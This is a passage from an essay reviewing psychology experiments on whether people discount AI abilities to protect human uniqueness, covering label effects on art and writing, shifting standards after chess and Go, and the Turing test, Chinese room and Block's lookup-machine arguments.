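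The difference is small, about 0.23 standard deviations. Both groups also learned something about robots, in addition to feeling more or less threatened, and the reassured group read that robots only appear to have agency. Without a third group that read neither argument, it is unclear whether the threat lowered the importance people gave to agency or the reassurance raised it.

In the second and third experiments, participants also rated the importance of experience, which included emotion, desire and personality. The ratings stayed just above 6 regardless of what people had read, whereas Santoro and Monin had found that similar traits gained importance. Xu and colleagues suggest that experience seemed important to everyone because all their participants read about robots of some kind. They also suggest that logic and computation held steady in earlier research because people had long regarded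 these as things machines do. This explains computation better than communicating, which Santoro and Monin listed as a shared attribute and Xu and colleagues counted as part of agency.

### Creativity as a career plan

People can also revalue human abilities because they need a job. In nine studies with 2,320 participants, researchers looked at which skills people emphasize when automation threatens their prospects. In one, 441 people imagined they were new computer science graduates and chose three skills to mention in a job application. Those who had read about competition from automation chose an average of 1.35 creative skills, compared with 0.93 for those who had read about competition from foreign workers and 0.81 for those who had read about neither.

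Students and professionals also showed some preference for creativity. Science and engineering students who had read about automation chose more courses in creativity than technical courses, while those who had read about foreign workers or about neither showed no clear preference. In another study, 73% of working adults who had read about automation preferred to apply to a company with a creative culture over one with an analytical culture, compared with 58% of those who had read about foreign workers.

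This looks more like a response to realistic threat than to distinctiveness threat. An applicant who thinks machines will take over the technical work has a practical reason to advertise something else. If people had mainly wanted to feel human, they might also have emphasized social skills, because love and relationships are among the traits the AI effect makes more important. But in the one study that offered social skills as a full third option, people facing automation chose them less than creative or technical skills. This may be because, as a preliminary survey found, people thought machines were unlikely to replace social skills but also unlikely to make those skills more important at work.

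In the last study, people who read that AI was proficient in creativity still favoured creative skills, about as much as people who read that it was proficient in analysis. In a separate check, people who read that AI was creative rated it as more creative, which suggests that people believed the description. It seems, then, that people can accept a machine's ability and still advertise the same ability in themselves.

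People can also emphasize the traits they share with machines for practical reasons. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, an experiment with 2,370 participants, people who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as slightly more analytical than people who expected a human assessor. The difference reversed when the researchers asked them to think of reasons the AI might be able to consider emotion and intuition. These effects were very small, but they suggest that people were trying to please the assessor, whether human or AI.

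### When machines make people seem less human

A humanlike machine might also change people's idea of humanity without making humans seem any more special. *Artefacts of Change*, an article on humanoid robots, describes two possibilities: people may keep looking for something that sets humans apart, or they may come to see humans as more like machines. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found evidence of the second, which they attribute to assimilation, where an example shifts a person's judgment of a whole category towards that example.

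People trust politicians in general less, for instance, when they have just thought about one involved in a scandal. But an extreme example can have the opposite effect, called contrast, because people use it as a standard of comparison. In research that Kim and McGill cite, people judged themselves more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, and less athletic after doing so with the basketball player Michael Jordan.

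People credit a machine that seems to understand and express emotion with some mind, though less than they credit a person with. The machine seems similar enough to people that they group it with other things that have minds, and this lowers their judgment of humans. In the first of Kim and McGill's five main studies, participants who saw more social and emotional ability in robots credited them with more mind and were more willing to support inconsiderate and inhumane treatment of employees. In the second, people who saw such ability in machines attributed less humanity to other people.

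The dehumanizing effect depended on what the machine could do. When its abilities were incompatible with human abilities, people contrasted themselves with it instead. When only its cognitive ability seemed high, they attributed less mind to it and the effect was weaker. Santoro and Monin may have found something different because the advances people knew of then were mostly in cognitive tasks. News of a machine that is better at logic might make love and personality seem more important, while a machine that seems to feel might make people seem less human.

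Both findings could also be true of the same person, because the researchers measured different things. Santoro and Monin asked how essential a trait is to being human, and Kim and McGill asked how much mind actual people have. After a week with a charming robot at the front desk, a hotel guest might decide that feelings are what make us human and still pay less attention to the cleaner's feelings.

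In Kim and McGill's research, people saw less difference between humans and machines when the machine seemed most like them, and distinguished the two when the machine's abilities were foreign to humans. This assimilation of humans and similar machines is the opposite of what social identity theory predicts, which makes it hard to reconcile with the claim that people protect human distinctiveness.

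### Chess, Go and the shifting standard

The defensive reaction that Santoro and Monin noticed in conversation has a long history in AI. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter remarked that once somebody programs a mental function, people soon stop considering it essential to real thinking. He credited the idea to the computer scientist Larry Tesler and put it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said that he had actually defined intelligence, not AI, as whatever machines haven't done yet. His version describes the shifting standard more exactly, because people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

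Chess is the usual example. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that no program made only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought that any program able to beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

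In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. It could not discuss poetry or any other subject. Hofstadter had already changed his mind about chess a year earlier, when Kasparov lost a single game to the machine. He told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

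Go then took the place of chess. According to Slate's *Be Like Lee* (2016), many people argued that Go was different, "a more human game" that no computer could map exhaustively. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that some researchers claimed computers would never defeat the best humans at it. They were wrong, but Go did differ in a way that mattered to programmers. AlphaGo used neural networks to estimate its chances of winning, whereas earlier programs had used handwritten rules.

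People were right to change the standard after chess, though doing so may also have comforted them. Hofstadter had predicted, in effect, that any machine able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue could do that and almost nothing else, so he had to conclude either that it was generally intelligent, which was absurd, or that chess doesn't require general intelligence. Everyone should then have stopped using chess as a test, whether they had hoped machines would succeed or fail.

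Repeatedly changing one's idea of what is distinctively human doesn't prove bad faith. Engineers look for the easiest way to pass a test, so the first tests machines pass are often those that a narrow program can pass. People who sincerely chose chess, then Go, as a mark of intelligence would therefore have to keep changing their minds. Flaws in AI benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, can force similar changes. This justification for changing the standard is weaker when one system passes many different tests, because a narrow trick is then less likely to explain them all.

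A shifted standard can still do harm by making a prediction empty. If intelligence means whatever machines can't do, then "machines will never be intelligent" is true by definition and doesn't help anyone predict what machines will be able to do. Someone who believes it could also expect a program to break into a power company's computers next year, and refusing to call the program intelligent would not reduce the danger.

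### Accepting the machine's ability

In the experiments on human traits, researchers mostly asked what matters about people, so the results provide little evidence on whether participants would lower their estimate of a machine. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, asked about the machine directly. In a pilot study, 331 British adults read either that experts expected AI to surpass the most intelligent human, perhaps soon, or that experts thought it could never become smart in the way people are. They then rated how AI would compare with humans in the near future, from −3 (much less than human) to +3 (much more).

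People who had read the confident forecast rated AI's intelligence at 1.78, well above the human level, compared with −0.78 among the others. They rated its morality at −1.16, still well below the human level. This is what one would expect if people respond to threat by changing how much each trait matters and not how they rate the machine. They also expected more danger than the others did, at 5.08 against 4.05 on a 7-point scale.

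A second pilot study, with 374 people, described a fictional system called OmegaAI that had either identified a promising vaccine or produced biological nonsense. People again rated the successful system as much more intelligent (5.42 against 3.60 out of 7), but this time rated it slightly less dangerous. How dangerous people find a system seems to depend on what they imagine it doing with its intelligence.

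Participants may have been repeating what they had just read, so these results mainly show that people don't reject such claims outright. Myers and Everett didn't vary the threat separately, so feeling threatened might still make people accept less of the evidence.

Experts can change their minds in the same direction. Shin and colleagues (2023) quote Lee Sedol as saying that AlphaGo made him question human creativity and wonder whether the Go moves he knew were the right ones. He concluded that he needed to study more. Shin and colleagues found that human players made novel moves more often after programs like AlphaGo appeared, and that these moves became associated with better decisions.

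Hofstadter's change of mind was more painful. In 2022 he still argued in The Economist that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was clueless, because it gave confident answers to nonsensical questions. In a 2023 interview, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected machines to eclipse humans, perhaps soon. He found it hard to believe that so much apparent thought could come from this kind of neural network, and said the human mind might be less mysterious than he had supposed.

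Hofstadter had more reason than most to discount machines. He had spent decades writing about the depth of human thought, and he said that the new systems made him feel diminished. He nevertheless raised his estimate of what they could do, and became more afraid of them. For most of the forty years before that, machines were as limited as he believed, so someone with no feelings about human uniqueness might have held the same opinion. His earlier doubts therefore don't show that he had been discounting machines until denial became impossible.

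## Do people rate a machine's work lower because a machine made it?

To test whether people rate work lower because a machine made it, experimenters usually show everyone the same poem or painting, tell some people that a person made it and others that an AI did, and compare the ratings. Since the work is identical, any difference in ratings, called the label effect, must come from what people believe about its maker. The label effect comes closer to capability discounting than the reactions to robot pictures did, because participants have a performance to judge.

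A label also gives readers information about a work's likely quality, so a label effect doesn't prove that anyone is defending human uniqueness. Suppose a reader isn't very sure of her impression of a poem, so she bases 80% of her rating on that impression and 20% on what she expects from that kind of poet. She thinks the poem deserves 5 out of 7, and she expects 5 from human poets and 4 from machines. She will rate it 5 under a human name and 4.8 under a machine's (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4). She may be wrong about machines, but she would use the label on an unknown wine in the same way.

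### One painting, two labels

Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Defending humankind* that AI art threatens people because artistic creativity is one of the last abilities that seem uniquely human. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made. They also found it less creative and felt less awe. Both effects were stronger in people who believed that only humans can be creative.

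According to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023), listeners in the first experiment felt less awe at a piece of music when the label credited it to an AI. In the third experiment, an AI had made both paintings, including the one labeled as human-made. The whole difference in awe came from participants who scored high on the belief that only humans can be creative.

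People might show this pattern because they want to protect human uniqueness, but prior belief alone could also explain it, as with Kunda's smokers. If someone thinks only humans can be creative and learns that a machine painted a picture, they should conclude that no creativity went into it.

### The size of the effect

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people. On average, people responded to AI less favourably than to humans by 0.21 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to an AI about 56% of the time. The results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a strong aversion to AI (−1.20) to a strong preference for it (0.78).

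This average covers much more than label effects on finished works, including people's feelings about AI services and their willingness to use them. Zehnle and colleagues looked separately at judgments of performance and competence, which matter most for capability discounting. The table shows how the averages changed, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean a less favourable response to AI.

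| Period | Judgments such as competence | Feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.51 | −0.09 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.40 | −0.72 |
| 2015–2019 | −0.31 | −0.60 |
| From 2020 | 0.02 | −0.17 |

The experiments in the last row appeared by 2023. By then, people still felt somewhat worse about AI than about humans, but on average they no longer judged it less competent.

This doesn't fit well with the claim that people discount machines to protect human uniqueness. Machines became much more like humans over these years, so people should have had more reason to belittle them. Instead, judgments of machines' competence improved, as they would if people had noticed the machines getting better. The comparison is rough because researchers in 2005 and 2022 asked about different machines and different tasks, and few of the results are from before 2010. An average near zero could also hide some discounting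 if the newer machines were better than the humans they were compared with.

The effect is more persistent in art. In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, De Rooij (2025) combined experiments on pictures and found that an AI label moderately lowered judgments of meaning, including creativity and profundity, and slightly lowered feelings such as liking and awe. The label also slightly lowered ratings of basic visual qualities such as colour, though only six studies measured these. A label doesn't change a picture's colours, so it seems to have made people misjudge them.

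The penalty was weaker in younger people, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online. De Rooij told Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, that many experimenters had presented AI as an independent artist, which may make viewers think of machines replacing human artists. Artists mostly use AI as a material. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a reaction to a situation that viewers rarely encounter.

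In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran sixteen experiments with poems and stories from ChatGPT. Telling readers that AI was used lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business.

### When people have to guess the author

Outside the laboratory, pictures and poems often come with no reliable label of who or what made them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures. Image generators had made 26. The median participant got 60% right, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

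Participants also named a favourite picture, and the two most popular were by AI. Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture, as did 60% of those with the highest. Choosing at random would have given 52%, because 26 of the 50 pictures were by AI. So even the people who most disliked AI art had only a slight preference for human pictures when they weren't told which were which. The participants were readers of one blog who chose to take a test about AI art, so the public's results might differ.

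People tended to think that a human had made the pictures they liked. They judged their own favourite to be human work 76.6% of the time, while other participants thought the same of those pictures 54.6% of the time. The tendency was about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones.

Chen and colleagues found the same thing in poetry when they reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery, in which 230 people rated ten poems, half of them by AI, and then guessed whether a human or AI had written each one. People rated the AI poems higher. But for each extra point they gave a poem on the 7-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human had written it, whoever the real author was. Chen and colleagues also describe a music experiment by Shank and colleagues in which humans had composed every excerpt, and listeners still liked an excerpt less if they attributed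 it to AI.

These results have at least two explanations. People may enjoy a work more because they believe a person made it, or they may assume that a work that moves them must have been made by a person. If they reason the second way, their low opinion of machines could persist however much good work machines produce. A reader who thinks machines can't write moving poems will credit the moving ones to people and the dull ones to machines, so her experience will seem to prove her right. This can happen even if she doesn't care about human uniqueness, and learning which poems machines wrote might be enough to change her mind.

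### An argument and a headline

People can reasonably value a painting for its history, so it is hard to call a low rating of a machine's painting mistaken. Logical argument has clearer standards. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked readers to rate the reasoning in two texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI. The researchers didn't say which was which, but at least nine in ten readers guessed correctly.

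Readers without instruction in logic gave the AI text 3.56 and the human text 4.20. Readers who had received some instruction gave them 3.46 and 3.78, and this smaller difference wasn't statistically significant. The two groups rated the AI text about the same, but the instructed readers rated the human text lower.

Cun and colleagues concluded that preconceptions about AI affected the ratings. However, they used only one AI text and one human text, and the human text may simply have been better argued. They also documented an error in the AI's favour, as readers who preferred its text praised its evidence even though it cited studies that don't exist.

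In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested the effect of labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants thought headlines labeled as AI-generated were less accurate, whether or not they were true and whether or not a person had written them. The researchers attribute this to people assuming that an AI had done all the work. Doubting a headline that no journalist has checked is sensible, and it has nothing to do with how special humans are.

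### Effort, authenticity and consent

A painting may also seem less impressive if nobody worked hard on it. Researchers tested this explanation in four experiments with 2,039 participants. In the first, 131 students in Hong Kong rated the creativity of paintings in an Australian Aboriginal style, giving them 3.43 out of 5 when the supposed artist was an AI and 3.65 when it was a person. But the label did not detectably change the ratings of advertising posters (3.83 against 3.86) or ideas for new companies (3.45 against 3.43), although participants thought the AI had put less effort into both.

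The researchers suggested that people discount AI creativity in art but not in commerce. The design of their experiments might also explain the difference, because people who rated paintings saw both labels, while people who rated posters or business ideas saw only one. Comparison seems to make the effect larger. In the analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, the average effect was −0.38 when the same people judged both AI and humans and −0.19 when different people did. Other researchers found a bias in art mainly when people saw AI and human work together. These people favoured their own group by rating the human work higher, but they did not rate the AI work lower.

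In the fourth experiment, the researchers varied effort directly by changing how long they said each painting had taken. A longer time added 0.10 points to a painting's creativity rating, while a human label added 0.43. Even paintings labelled as quick human work scored higher than those labelled as slow AI work.

Effort may still matter more than these numbers suggest. The stated times changed perceived effort by only 0.66 points, whereas in the experiments on posters and business ideas, people rated humans' effort about 1.2 points higher than AI's. If effort has the same influence in each case, a gap of 1.2 points would account for a difference of about 0.18 points in creativity ratings (0.10 ÷ 0.66 × 1.2), or roughly two fifths of the label effect. This estimate is crude, but it leaves more than half of the effect to other explanations.

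Raj and colleagues emphasize authenticity. A reader who wants to hear from someone who has grieved loses something when she learns that ChatGPT wrote the poem about grief. Authenticity was also one of the three qualities in the students' creativity ratings. An AI isn't an Aboriginal artist, so it is accurate to rate its paintings lower on that quality.

These reasons are hard to rank with statistics alone. In one of Raj and colleagues' experiments, readers rated stories on how human, emotional, meaningful and authentic they were, and on how much effort had gone into them. Holding any one of these ratings constant made the label effect undetectable or even reversed it. Each rating can't be the entire cause, and readers who hear that an AI wrote a story probably lower all their ratings together.

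Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. If readers rated machine writing lower to protect human distinctiveness, we would expect a larger penalty for writing about human experience. In five experiments, Raj and colleagues compared first-person with third-person writing, poetry with prose, and human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They found no consistent differences in the penalty.

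In another experiment, with 1,526 people, some participants first read about AI's impressive emotional abilities, while others read about its cognitive abilities or about quantum computing. Reading about emotional abilities should increase the penalty if people feel that AI threatens human uniqueness, and reduce it if they merely doubt AI's competence. The penalty didn't detectably change, which gives little support to either explanation, unless the two effects cancelled out. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture did increase the penalty in a later experiment with 864 people, as the threat explanation predicts. But a milder attempt to humanize the AI had made no difference, and Raj and colleagues treated the later finding as preliminary.

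In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, participants on average valued art by humans working with AI less than art by humans alone but more than art by AI alone. An artist using a tool should threaten human uniqueness less than an independent machine does, but she has presumably done less of the work herself than one working alone. The intermediate rating therefore fits explanations based on effort and authenticity at least as well as one based on identity.

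Some people object to how developers trained these models, often on artists' work without permission or payment, and they may mark down the results in protest. Participants in the experiments with Aboriginal-style paintings had reason to object, because they learned that the AI had picked up the style from the artists' own paintings. An experimenter could test for this objection by telling half the participants that the artists had agreed and been paid. The threat to human uniqueness should stay much the same, because the machine would paint just as well, so a smaller penalty in that half would suggest that the objection is part of the cause.

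People may also have seen a lot of bad AI work and expect more of the same. Experiments can test this by telling participants how well a machine performs. In the experiments that Zehnle and colleagues combined, the average response was −0.53 when the AI was worse than humans, −0.23 when it was equally good and −0.11 when it was better. If threat to human uniqueness were the main influence, the better machine should have received the worst response. But the average was negative even for the better machine, which people who cared only about performance would have preferred. The responses included feelings as well as judgments, so participants may have believed that the machine was better and still disliked it.

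### Robots that can do everything humans can

Another approach is to tell participants that a machine already matches humans and ask what they think it lacks. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, did this in several of their six experiments. In one, 201 people saw a picture of a woman who worked in a health shop. The researchers told some of them that she was human and others that she was a robot from the near future, indistinguishable from a human in every way and able to do everything human employees can do.

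On a scale from 0 to 10, people gave the woman 7.01 for qualities such as consciousness, empathy and a soul when they thought she was human, and 1.72 when they thought she was a robot. They also rated the service lower when they thought she was a robot (5.27 against 6.83). But this rating combined three questions about how comfortable they would feel in the shop, how likely they would be to visit it, and whether the service would be effective. Only the last is about ability, so the lower rating might mean that people expected poor service or only that they would rather shop elsewhere.

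De Freitas and colleagues concluded that people deny capabilities to perfectly humanlike robots when it suits them, rather than attributing capabilities rationally. The shop experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that behaves exactly like a person would be conscious, and someone can believe it wouldn't be and still trust its advice on vitamins.

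Another of the experiments counts against the identity explanation, because more distinctiveness threat didn't make people less comfortable with a robot. Two hundred people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't, and then saw a picture of a humanlike robot. Those who had heard that robots could have minds felt more distinctiveness threat (5.06 against 4.08) but were also more comfortable with the robot working in a shop (5.11 against 3.88). The two groups had similar levels of fear for jobs and safety.

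De Freitas and colleagues also measured how strongly people put humans first morally, for instance by whether they agreed that humans should always have the right to use robots as they like. In a sample of 610, the 65% who scored highest rated the humanlike robot's service 1.27 points below a human's, while the others rated the two about the same. So the penalty depends on the person, as identity protection would predict. But the penalty could also come from a moral preference for humans, even among people who don't doubt what the robot can do.

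The last experiment is the most relevant because it varied people's reasons for wanting the robots to lack a mental capacity. De Freitas and colleagues told 519 people about robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. Some also read that the robots worked in radioactive mines, where they would die early. On a scale from 0 to 100, this group rated the robots' capacity to understand harm to themselves at 40, compared with 47 among people who read nothing about mines and 49 among people who read that the robots would wear out naturally. Moral concern for the robots also fell, from 51 to 35.

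People do something similar with animals. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people thought kangaroos were less capable of suffering when told that kangaroos were food. Participants in the robot study may have denied the robots' awareness to feel less guilty about the mines. If so, a wish did change what they thought a machine could do, but it was a wish to avoid guilt rather than a wish for humans to be unique. They may also have reasoned that nobody would build a mining robot able to dread its own death.

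### Competence denial

The most direct support for the claim is *Defending Human Identity*, a poster by Jiaqian Wang of the National University of Singapore, shown at the 2026 convention of the Association for Psychological Science in Barcelona. Wang (2026) summarizes ten studies of zero-sum beliefs about humans and AI, which hold that one side can gain only if the other loses. Wang reports that these beliefs make AI seem a greater threat to human identity, which causes aversion to it, and that people defend themselves by denying AI's competence and refusing to identify with it. The effect is larger when the AI is superior and when the task is one that humans and AI share.

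Competence denial sounds like capability discounting, and the effect was larger for superior machines, as identity protection predicts. But only a two-sentence abstract appears to be public, and it doesn't give the number of participants, the effect sizes or the wording of any question. It is unclear, for example, whether participants rejected good evidence of the AI's competence or had little evidence and guessed unfavourably. The larger effect for superior AI also fits poorly with the averages from Zehnle and colleagues, in which people responded best to machines that outperformed humans.

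Zero-sum beliefs could also affect how people judge machines through concerns other than identity. In *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis study whether people think that more autonomous machines leave them with less autonomy. Someone who worries about losing control over her work or expects AI to take her job has a practical complaint. Wang's studies would have to separate these concerns from identity to support the claim.

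Wang also reports that the effect is weaker for dangerous tasks. It's unclear from the abstract whether the tasks tested endanger whoever does them, as bomb disposal does, or everyone else. In the first case, people may readily admit that a machine is good at a job they don't want. In the second, people would discount machines least in the cases that matter for catastrophe estimates.

### When people prefer the machine

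People often take advice from machines willingly, though a general need to put humans first should make them reluctant. De Freitas and colleagues cite experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore in which people preferred algorithmic to human judgment, and other research in which customers preferred a machine in embarrassing situations, where a human might judge them. Qin, Zhou and colleagues reviewed the conflicting findings in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) and proposed a framework that relates people's preference to capability and personalization. A person may want a computer to estimate the cost of a house repair but a doctor to choose a treatment, because she thinks her medical case is unusual.

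The result also depends on which humans AI is compared with. In the experiments that Zehnle and colleagues combined, people responded to AI less favourably than to human experts (−0.27) but about as favourably as to humans who weren't experts (0.01). If they were trying to protect the whole species, they should have favoured the non-experts over AI too. They seem more likely to have been judging who would do the job well. They may also have felt a narrower attachment to the professions, as Turing's remark about intellectuals would suggest.

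People can still underrate machines to their own detriment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. This is a real bias against machines, but it begins when a machine fails, whereas a threat to human uniqueness should be greatest when a machine succeeds.

### From poems to dangerous abilities

Even if people rated work labeled as machine-made lower entirely to protect human uniqueness, we would learn little from that about catastrophe estimates. A reader may value a poem differently depending on who wrote it, but software for breaking into a bank works or fails regardless of its author. Denying that a machine has a soul doesn't make it less dangerous, and some people would fear a capable machine more if it felt no empathy.

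The penalty is also small. Suppose the full 6.2% reduction in ratings of creative writing carried over to estimates of future machine capability. The woman in the earlier example would lower her probability of dangerously capable machines from 50% to 46.9%, and her catastrophe estimate from 10% to about 9.4%. The penalty would have to be far larger for dangerous abilities than for creative writing to explain why one person's estimate is 1% and another's is 30%.

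A label experiment could test this. Researchers could show security specialists the same plan for breaking into a computer network, attribute it to either a human or an AI, and ask how likely it was to succeed. They could first give some of the specialists a text that threatened human uniqueness but contained no information about what AI can do. If the threat mainly lowered estimates for the plan attributed to AI, that would be good evidence that people discount an AI capability relevant to catastrophic risk. The researchers could also try the plan on a test network to see which estimates were more accurate.

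## When is "it only imitates" a sound objection?

People who doubt that a machine can do very much often say that it only imitates. Some mean that the machine has no experience, so it feels nothing even when it writes a sad poem. Others mean that it doesn't understand what it produces. Still others mean that it will fail when a task differs from the examples it learned from.

Suppose an engineering firm has a program that learned from thousands of old bridge designs, and asks it to design a bridge over a river with an unusually soft bed. If the design is right, the bridge will stand even if the program feels no pride in its work or has no idea what a bridge is. But if the program can only rearrange old designs, and none of them suits a soft bed, the bridge may fall down.

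So only the claim about whether imitation carries over to new tasks is directly about what a machine can do. A lack of understanding might explain why a machine fails at new tasks, but someone still has to show that it fails.

Knowing whether a machine can feel wouldn't tell anyone whether it can design a bridge. Experience matters mainly for other reasons. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes the risks of misjudging whether AI can feel. People who wrongly deny that it can could leave billions of digital minds to suffer. People who wrongly assume that it can could oppose safety measures as brainwashing or give dangerous systems more freedom.

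### An oral exam for machines

In the original version of Turing's imitation game, an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In 1950 he predicted that within about fifty years, machines would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

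Turing defended the imitation game against Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Jefferson was objecting that machines lack both experience and understanding. Turing answered that nobody can feel another person's thoughts either. He argued that we credit other people with thinking because of what they say and do, so we should either credit a machine that does as well or doubt that anyone but ourselves thinks.

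Turing also pointed out that examiners already question students in person to find out whether they understand something or have "learnt it parrot fashion." He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep this up.

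An oral exam is a good check on parroting because the follow-up questions go beyond what the student has prepared. It therefore tests whether a performance carries over to new questions, and most people would also take a good result as evidence of understanding. But it is a poor test of experience, because someone who has read a great deal about seasickness could answer questions about it very well without having been on a boat.

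Ada Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine comes closest to the claim that performance won't carry over. She wrote that the engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", and people who share her view often say that a machine can never do anything new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't simply grow from what they were taught, and that machines frequently surprised him. He thought that people who deny machines can surprise us assume that anyone who knows a set of facts immediately knows everything that follows from them. Go is a counterexample, because its rules determine the best move, but knowing them isn't enough to find it.

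Surprise is weak evidence of ability, because a roll of the dice can also be surprising. Turing admitted that machines often surprised him because he had been careless in working out what they would do. A more relevant question would have been whether the surprising results were any good.

Turing wrote that when someone explains how a machine could do a supposedly impossible thing, critics are rarely impressed, because any mechanical method seems "rather base" to them. But a base method can still work. The critics' reaction resembles the shifting standard for intelligence.

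### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that machines don't understand comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He did not object to using computers to study the mind.

One of his examples was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A human reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give such answers too.

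Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. When Chinese symbols come in, he uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to hand out, identifying them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the incoming symbols as stories and questions, and the outgoing ones as answers. He becomes so good at this that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

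Searle argues that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, because a program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their form, and a person can follow any such rules without understanding what the symbols mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* expresses this as the claim that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics, and identifies a second claim his case rests on, that brains cause minds.

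Probably the best reply came from critics at Berkeley, who said that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so nothing in the system could.

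This last step is doubtful. If he instead memorised a chess program written in a code that hid what it was about, he could beat a grandmaster without knowing that he had played a game. The procedure would be good at chess, although he wouldn't know how to play. So asking the man can't settle whether the memorised Chinese program understands anything, though the example doesn't prove that it does.

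Even if Searle was right, his Chinese room argument supports only the claim that programs don't understand. He stipulated that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's, so the argument gives no reason to expect bad answers. Some people also object that a simulation is never the real thing, which holds for many things but not all. A simulated fire doesn't burn anything, but a simulated pocket calculator gives real sums. A good imitation of a plan, a proof or a piece of computer code is likewise a real one.

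Searle is also a poor example of someone defending human distinctiveness. He thought it obvious that machines can think, because he regarded humans as machines. He allowed that Martians with very different brains might understand things, and that people might one day build an artificial brain that did. He did suspect his opponents of having a motive, and wrote that he couldn't easily imagine how anyone "not in the grip of an ideology" would find the Berkeley reply plausible.

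### A machine that looks up its answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could pass Turing's test without thinking. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After each further reply from the interrogator, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far.

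Block thought this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every answer in advance. He compared it to a man who seems like a chess genius to anyone who doesn't know that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other. If Block was right, a system could respond sensibly to anything and still not be intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how it produces its responses.

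Block was ruling out one particular way of producing answers. He said it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny intelligence to Martians merely because they processed information differently. A later reply to him, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters here, not the nature of its internal processes.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considered an estimate by George Miller that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. He supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives

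(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. This is a fair answer in philosophy, but it is no help to someone who suspects that an actual chatbot works in this way. A system that had stored a billion billion conversations would hold only one in 10¹⁴⁸² of them. If it keeps responding sensibly to questions that nobody prepared it for, it can't be looking up whole answers.

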